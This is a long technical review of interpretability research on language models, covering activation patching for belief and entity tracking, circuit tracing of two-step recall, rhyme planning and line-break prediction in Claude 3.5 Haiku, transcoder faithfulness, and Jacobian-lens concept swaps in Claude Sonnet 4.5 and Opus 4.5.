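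The researchers also tried stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models could answer the questions when the stories had no visibility sentences, but none could do so consistently when the stories included them. The researchers patched only Qwen on the stories without visibility sentences and found the same binding and answer lookbacks.

Another test used BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs, on Llama 3 70B only. Patching the last token redirected the answer in layers 33–51 and transferred it after layer 59, close to the earlier ranges. However, the labels occupied different subspaces from those in the restaurant stories. The model may follow the same steps on both kinds of story, but a tool that finds a label in one might not find it in the other.

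Information that patching can trace through a model this large may not affect what the model does. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) studied models that call outside programs, where one call may depend on the result of another. In Llama 3.3 70B, patching the representation of these dependencies at layers 60 and 78 changed what a classifier could read at a later call. At layer 78, it did not change the model's behaviour. The model has only 80 layers, so little computation remains for such a late patch to affect, and the null result is weak evidence that the model never uses the information.

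### Longer lists need more than positions

A story with two drinks has no middle item. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 items and found that order labels alone can't explain how models retrieve them. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Their prompts ask a model to connect pairs or triples, a task known as entity binding. They distinguish three kinds of pointer:

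- A *positional* pointer refers to a place in the list, as an order label does.
- A *lexical* pointer refers to the word in the question and finds whatever goes with it.
- A *reflexive* pointer refers directly to the answer's own token.

One pair of prompts can distinguish positional, lexical and reflexive pointers. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves. The vector at the last token of the second prompt is then patched into the original. A positional pointer leads to "jam", because Ann is second in the second prompt and jam is the second item in the original. A lexical pointer leads to "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original, and a reflexive pointer leads to "pie", which is what she loves in the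 second prompt. If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

In lists of 20 items, the positional pointer controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the others were items near the right position, which suggests that the pointer gave only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive pointers were more precise and had more influence in the middle. The same pattern appeared in all nine models, although the positional pointer was stronger in the larger Qwen models.

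A reflexive pointer is useful when the answer comes before the word the question mentions, because a token can't receive information from later tokens. If "Tim" comes before "tea", the model can answer "Who loves tea?" by storing a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and following it when it reaches the question.

But patching a pointer to "pie" has the same effect on the output as patching the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with "cod" as the second prompt's answer, a word that doesn't appear in the original prompt. Patching at the last layer before retrieval didn't make the model output "cod", presumably because the original prompt had no "cod" to retrieve. Patching one layer later did, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

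They then combined the three pointers in one causal model. If *p*, *l* and *r* are the list positions to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead, the score for item *i* is

score(*i*) = *w*_pos × bell curve(*i*; centre *p*) + *w*_lex(*l*) if *i* = *l* + *w*_ref(*r*) if *i* = *r*

The bell curve can be wider in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights can vary with position. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights to patching results from Gemma 2 2B and tested the fitted model on held-out combinations of positions.

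On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the combined model scored 0.95. A model that always chose the item at position *p* scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item equal probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the combined model's score to 0.85, so the positional pointer's vagueness is an important part of the explanation.

The 0.95 comes from comparing probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of positions, so it doesn't mean that the causal model predicted 95% of individual answers. The causal model describes how the three pointers compete once the language model has them, but not how the language model computes them. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and a second task, but the researchers did not fit the combined model to the models with 70 billion parameters or more.

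These findings are consistent with the two-drink result. When Prakash and colleagues patched the answer pointer, a lexical pointer would have kept the answer as "coffee", and a reflexive pointer to "tea" would have matched nothing. The model's answer was "beer", so the positional pointer must have dominated in those stories. But the algorithm Prakash and colleagues proposed is only part of how models bind entities in longer texts.

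The label may also be more complex than a single position in a list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid with one index for the entity and another for the relation. Patching within the subspace that holds these indices changed the models' answers in systematic ways.

### Pointers, biases and beliefs in 2026

Follow-up work suggests that little of this mechanism is specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared stories about false beliefs with questions about outdated photographs and short Python programs. A photograph of a food truck still shows its old location after the truck moves. Similarly, a copy of a Python list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list gives the new values.

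They patched every attention head's output at the last token in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models Prakash and colleagues had used. Heads in layers 29–35 mostly responded to whether a belief, photograph or list was out of date, and later heads retrieved the answer. When the prompts differed in whether something was out of date, the heads' effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the Python task. Adding a direction derived from the photograph prompts to 22 of the belief heads shifted belief answers by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the direction derived from the belief prompts.

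Sahin and colleagues also point out that a pointer is hard to tell from a bias when there are only two possible answers. A signal to look at the old location would have much the same effect as a general push towards whatever came first. The two-drink stories have the same problem, which makes the experiment with three drinks more valuable than its place in an appendix suggests.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested pointers more directly by patching attention patterns. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the prompt then swaps the contents of R and S, so the right answer for Box R becomes "sock". They patched attention patterns from a prompt whose answer was the first object into one group of heads in Gemma 2 9B. This raised the logit for "rabbit", the first object in the original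 prompt, by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the logit for the new object rose by 0.26. The control is weak evidence because attention weights alone can't introduce a word that isn't in the prompt, but the main result shows that these heads help determine where the model attends.

They also found that the models seem to mostly work out the relevant change when they reach the question, rather than updating every box after a swap. The labels showed up in both queries and keys in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama.

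The visibility lookback may also be unnecessary when a prompt states a belief outright. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" with stories where the model has to infer Anna's belief from what she saw. Changing what the character saw changed 99% of the inferred beliefs but hardly affected the stated ones.

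They then used DAS to find the subspace that holds the colour. Patching it changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief, so this subspace doesn't mark the colour as a belief. A separate subspace at the question seems to select between what Anna thinks and what is true. Steele and colleagues say it may correspond to part of the lookback, but that they would need to test the queries and keys to find out. They patched models with at least 7 billion parameters, but none as large as Llama 3 70B.

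## Two-step recall, rhyme and line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published the first detailed claims about algorithms inside a commercial model in public use. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku.

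Most of the experiments described so far copied whole activations or trained a rotation to find a variable the researchers already had in mind. The Anthropic team instead began by dividing the model's computation into millions of small pieces. They diagrammed how the pieces influence one another on a single prompt, and only then intervened to test the diagram.

### A more readable substitute for the MLPs

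A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons is hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of *features*, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the real MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

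The imitation is far from exact. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The error was only 11.5% for a small research model with 18 layers, but when the researchers ran that model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, it matched the original's next token only half the time. (They tested it on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

To get around this, the researchers build a separate replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and reuses the real model's attention patterns instead of computing its own. The corrections force its output to match the real model's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

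With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The researchers then sort related features into groups by hand and name them.

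The graphs reuse the real attention patterns, so they don't show why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of a feature that marks the text after "B" as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Lieberum and colleagues found much the same limitation when studying Chinchilla.

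Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published a selection of these successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Testing a graph on the real model

A graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. To test it, the researchers change a group of features, add the resulting change to Haiku's MLP outputs, and measure the effect on other features and on the answer.

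A feature intervention is much more specific than patching a whole activation, because it changes only what the chosen features contribute. However, the experimenter also chooses how strong the change is. To inhibit a feature, the team usually sets it to a negative multiple of its original value, although features are never negative when the model runs normally. In one experiment, they replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym". The answer changed only when the synonym features were set to about four times their natural strength, and the team used six times. These interventions are therefore more likely to produce unnatural states than copying an activation from a real run.

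Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues apply each intervention over a range of layers and block its indirect effects within that range. They point out that features there are guaranteed to respond as the graph predicts, so they treat the model's output as the most important evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the real one, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a short chain of steps in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

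### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The shortcut goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

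The researchers labeled the groups before measuring any effects, then inhibited them one at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model then answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give an answer that was not a capital.

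The most important test replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A causal model with a variable for the state predicts this result. Other swaps also worked, though places that weren't US states needed stronger injections.

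This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt, but a patch that carried the word "Sacramento" would have had the same effect. To rule that out, one could inject the same "California" features into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent the state, Haiku should answer "Los Angeles".

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

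Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

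When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" found in a different poem. "Green" became a likely last word only when they made these changes at the line break. The features also influenced the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" feature helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

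The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected features overrode the rhyme. One line the paper lists as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" features represent the word's meaning at least as much as the word itself.

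The 70% result shows that a word injected at the line break can control how the line ends, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku chooses a word there without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Outside researchers can't patch Haiku, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used ordinary activation patching, which requires no transcoder. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the residual stream from one run into the other. They counted how many of the completed couplets rhymed with the last word of the line they had copied from.

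The table shows the results of patching all layers at once in some of the larger models, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching every layer at the last word is almost the same as changing the word, so the middle column mainly confirms that the experiment works. The more informative result is in the last column, where only Gemma-3-27B, of the 14 models tested, made much use of information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed the influence moving from the last word to the line break around layer 30, with a peak of 63% at layer 33.

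Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. When they used path patching to change only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of couplets switched rhyme. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. They used only five pairs of prompts, though, and the confidence interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%.

Linear classifiers could also predict the upcoming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, even though patching there had almost no effect. Someone using only classifiers would have concluded that these models plan.

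The experiment counts any rhyming word as a success, so even in Gemma-3-27B the patch may transfer only a rhyme sound. The claim about Haiku is stronger because it involves particular words.

Whether a model plans at the line break doesn't depend on size alone. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) could change the rhyme by steering at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a feature in the Gemma model for words that rhyme with "night". This feature tended to be active on the last word of the first line and at the line break that follows, but not at the break after the second line, where there is no rhyme left to plan.

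Other models seem to choose the rhyme late. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that larger Qwen3 models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, and rhyming features then produce the last word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) raises a problem for the test with "green". In seven experimental settings with open models and open transcoders, steering also worked only at one position, where the model produces the rhyming word, but *any* steering direction had its largest effect there. A sharp effect at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a plan there. Nothing the researchers did at the line break changed the rhyme. They note that their models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku,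 so the mechanism could still exist at Haiku's size.

### Knowing when to break a line

In October 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues on the Anthropic team, described a longer algorithm that Haiku uses to continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but its input doesn't include character counts or the line width.

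In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. They propose that Haiku does the following:

1. Count the characters since the last line break.
2. Estimate the line width from earlier lines.
3. Compare the two to get the number of characters remaining.
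4. Compare that number with the length of the next word.

The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than along one direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The model stores the line width at the line breaks, on a similar curve.

Attention heads compare the two. A head's query comes from the current count and its key from the width, and the head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other. A simplified version with a circle shows why this works. Let each character be 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head rotates the count by a further 16°, the match is

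cos(100° − 84° − 16°) = cos(0°) = 1

At a count of 20, the match is only cos(44°), or 0.72. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters remain, and the same rotation works for any width. If the count and width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

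A single head's output can be similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17, so one head isn't enough. Haiku uses several heads with different rotations, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the whole range.

For the final decision, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A simple classifier using such a boundary scored 0.91 on real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

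Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count by changing it inside the model:

patched = original − average at the true count + average at the new count

They did this at three early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Setting those dimensions to zero greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The same kinds of intervention worked for the number of characters remaining.

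These interventions show that the model uses both the count and the width. The evidence for how it compares them comes from the weights of the attention heads, which align each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer does not do this.

The researchers also used the algorithm to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive mostly looked like code. This evidence is useful because the test changes only the input text, so it doesn't create unnatural internal states.

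The team had first tried to solve the problem with classifiers and patching alone, which "turned out poorly". They didn't know to treat line width and character count as separate variables, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. Patching can test a proposed variable, but the team needed the features to work out which variables to propose.

The account is still incomplete. For example, Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models have features similar to Haiku's, which respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. It also reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

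### Does the substitute follow the same steps?

All of these studies began with a learned substitute for parts of the model, and the substitute may compute the same outputs in a different way. Researchers can check for this with a task whose mechanism is already known. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and prompted the model with "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

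Goodfire found features that favour larger numbers, but the match was partial. The most influential feature promoted year endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another responded only when the starting year was 1711, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Goodfire didn't intervene on the features and chose them from a single prompt, so using more prompts might have given a cleaner result.

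*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case where a transcoder misrepresents how the original network works. The network computes absolute values by applying the same rule to every input. When one input appeared often enough in the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, as if the network had memorised it. Olah mostly fixed this by also training the transcoder to match how the network responds to small changes in its input.

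Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the cross-layer design makes the problem worse. They built a two-layer network that checks whether inputs *a* and *b* differ and whether *c* and *d* differ, then outputs "true" if both pairs do. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer, so it had replaced a two-step algorithm with a one-step lookup table.

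They attribute this to the training penalty. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Writing equally to nine layers incurs about three times the penalty of writing to one, while using nine separate features would incur nine times as much. Training therefore favours early features that produce the result directly. As expected, their transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that each handle a single layer did not show this pattern.

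The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B recalls the word "sell" in a standard software licence. With single-layer transcoders, they found general grammar features for present-tense verbs, and steering these features changed "sell" to "selling", even in a licence they had made up. The graph from cross-layer transcoders had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues think this graph missed a real step, but they say they don't know the model's true mechanism.

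Anthropic had already acknowledged this risk in "Circuit Tracing", which gives an example where the cross-layer design collapses a chain of seven steps into one and warns that this could hide real interactions. In the comments on the February 2026 post, a reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that two models could multiply correctly on every input and still use different methods. Lange's stricter standard is the right one for claims about algorithms. Another reader had tried one of the proposed fixes, a separate penalty for each layer, and saw little difference in how features were spread across layers.

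This bias casts less doubt on the intermediate step in the Dallas graph than on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The bias makes intermediate steps disappear, so it would not explain why one appears in the graph, and the swap to California was made in the real model. A biased transcoder would, however, produce such a shortcut.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by tracing the same task through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones, and these fell into six groups much like those in Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Steering any other group except "state" also changed the answer, in ways that fit the group's proposed role.

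They then tested 50 similar questions. Rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed most answers from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model had completed the first step but failed at the second. The result also shows that the two-step route isn't specific to one prompt about Dallas, although the evidence for other cities comes from a different model.

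## Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic had to train a transcoder with millions of features before it could swap "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In July 2026, its interpretability team published a way to make such swaps with much less work and tried it on many more prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but never writes down. "Global workspace" is a term from neuroscience for information that many parts of a brain can use at once. The team worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

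### A direction for each word

A word's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector *u* for that word. Applying *u* to a vector from a middle layer is less reliable, because the remaining layers still change that vector. The team's Jacobian lens approximates the effect of those layers with a single matrix.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope gives the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with one entry of the middle-layer vector. For each layer, the researchers compute

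*J* = average of ∂(final vector at token *t*′) / ∂(middle-layer vector at token *t*)

over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, all tokens *t*, and all tokens *t*′ at or after *t*. A small change δ in the middle-layer vector then changes the final vector by about *J*δ, and the word's logit by about *u* · *J*δ. This equals the dot product of δ with *uJ*, so *v* = *uJ* is the word's direction at that layer. Moving an activation along *v* makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word now or later.

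Attribution patching also uses slopes but takes them from one prompt. On a prompt about spiders' legs, the direction that raises the logit for "8" might well include the concept of a spider. Averaging the slopes over unrelated texts mostly removes such connections.

The researchers read an activation by scoring every word in the vocabulary this way and looking at the highest-scoring words. They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the model. In the first third or so of Sonnet 4.5, these words make little sense. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they often name something relevant to the task.

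### How the swap works

To exchange two words, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix *V* and compute how much of each the activation *h* contains. They write these two amounts as *c*. If σ(*c*) is the same pair in reverse order, then

patched = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Suppose the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", so σ(*c*) − *c* is (−2.5, 2.5). The patched activation is (0.5, 3, 2). The third entry stays the same because both directions are zero there.

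Real word directions overlap, so the method has to avoid counting the shared part twice. If the direction for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation with the same amounts of each word would be (3.3, 0.4, 2). Dot products with the two directions would give 3.3 and 2.3, both too high. The method instead uses the pseudoinverse of *V*, which finds the amounts that reproduce the activation's component in the plane of the two directions. This recovers 3 and 0.5, and swapping them gives (2.3, 2.4, 2).

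Unlike ordinary patching, this swap needs no second prompt, because "ant" gets the strength that "spider" had in the same run. The lens directions come from unrelated text, unlike the trained directions in the Alpaca study, so fitting the directions to the task can't explain a successful swap.

### From spider to ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the concepts "spider" and "ant" at every token, the model answered "6".

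Similar swaps worked on other kinds of unspoken steps. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet gave the Chinese word for "big". Replacing the unspoken English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", replacing the unspoken "fight" with "light" changed the end of the second line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which fits the earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance.

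The researchers then tested 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. A swap counted as successful only if the answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

All 50 concepts are single tokens, and the lens works much less well on words of more than one token. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change that. Gurnee and colleagues did get "German" when they instead used directions computed from the model's average activations just before it would write each name.

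### Does the swap bring the answer with it?

The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case swapping it in would push the model towards "6" without any second step. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers, over different ranges of layers. If swapping the concepts worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that later layers turn the concept into an answer, although a median doesn't rule out hidden answers on some prompts.

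They also asked how much of a concept's influence depends on the lens directions. For each unspoken concept in 90 two-step prompts, they averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. They subtracted the average over all concepts and split the resulting vector into a lens part and a remainder. The lens part is a sum of at most 25 word directions and typically accounts for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the new concept's answer.

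| Swapped part | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens part | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row is a form of mediation analysis. Most of the effect of "everything else" disappears when the lens part can't change, so that effect must have come through changes to the lens part in later layers. Although the lens part is small, the model seems to mainly use it for the second step.

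In a broader test, the researchers zeroed the ten strongest active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but its scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. On school maths problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning and could read intermediate results from that text instead of holding them internally.

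He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give a stricter test for hidden answers. They built small networks whose modules pass messages to one another. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They patch the message about the football from the second story into the first, then ask where the football is. "Room" means the message had no effect, and "kitchen" means it contained a finished answer. "Hospital" means the message contained Bill's name, which the receiving module then looked up in the first story.

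An ordinary patch often can't distinguish a finished answer from a name the model still has to look up, because both lead to the same output. He and Wu trained two networks that differed only in their training data, and an ordinary patch gave the same result for both. A test with three possible answers distinguished them. One network gave the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the looked-up answer in all 512. The test also worked in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where patching a name raised the number of looked-up answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

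He and Wu suggest testing the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found in the same way. The lens swaps already avoid part of the problem, since a direction averaged over unrelated text can't contain an answer computed on a second prompt. A direct test could patch an activation from a question about where ants live into the question about spiders' legs. If the model answered "nest", that would indicate that the activation carried a finished answer, while "6" would indicate that it carried the concept of an ant.

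### One swap, several questions

If a direction represents a country, the same swap should work for any question about that country. Swapping "France" for "China" made Sonnet give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent, so the swapped directions couldn't have encoded only a single answer, such as the capital.

The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials: 42 of 48 for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. The claim that many different operations can read the same direction therefore has good support for countries but very little for number words.

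Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. In the three-number example, a double swap would give (−2, 5.5, 2), which has a negative amount of "spider" and more "ant" than there was "spider" originally. The extra 25 successes are therefore weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, which makes sense because exchanging two small amounts changes little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that swaps of number words may fail because the model handles small numbers without using lens directions, or because its working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's token.

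### Changing the report but not the text

Some swaps changed the model's answers to questions about a text without changing how it continued the text. In one experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model said "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

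Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whichever task the model had, so the lens alone couldn't show that the continuation didn't depend on it. However, the swap didn't change the passage's own tokens, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to them, even if the same kind of direction mattered there.

A test of character counts doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers made the swap at every token. They used text with a fixed line width, like that in the line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. In one example, this changed the model's stated count from 46 to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, the model answered S instead of F. But when it continued the text, it still broke the line in the same place.

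This test is weak for a different reason. The swap probably had very little to exchange, because number words were almost entirely absent from the lens when the model was only continuing the text. The test shows that the lens directions don't hold the count Sonnet uses for line breaks, but it doesn't show that Sonnet would ignore a count stored there. The line-break study found that Haiku represents this count along a curve in several dimensions, and a similar curve in Sonnet would explain the result.

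The same direction can also have different roles in different layers. The researchers gave the model 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip involving croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in layers 38–54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating the direction in layers 75–92 made "France" less likely in both cases. The model seems to use the concept first to decide what not to say, and later to produce the word.

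### Three numbers in order

The best evidence for a sequence of steps comes from arithmetic. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Working this out step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. At the last token, all three numbers begin to rise in the lens rankings together, but 21 reaches the top first, around layer 71. The number 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers.

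In an appendix to the paper, the researchers checked this order with activation patching that doesn't use the lens directions. To change the first sum from 21 to another value *x*, they subtracted the average activation for 21 and added the average for *x*, as the line-break study had done with character counts. They patched one layer at a time and checked whether the model gave the answer that *x* implies. They then repeated the experiment for 42 and 49.

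| Patched number | Where patching changed the answer |
|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | Only in the last few layers |

Patching the first sum worked only within its range of layers. This is hard to explain if the average for a sum of 21 mainly contained the final answer. In that case, patching it should also have worked in the last layers, as patching 49 did. It seems to stop working because the model has already used the sum.

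In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also swapped lens directions on the same expression.

| Swap | Implied answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
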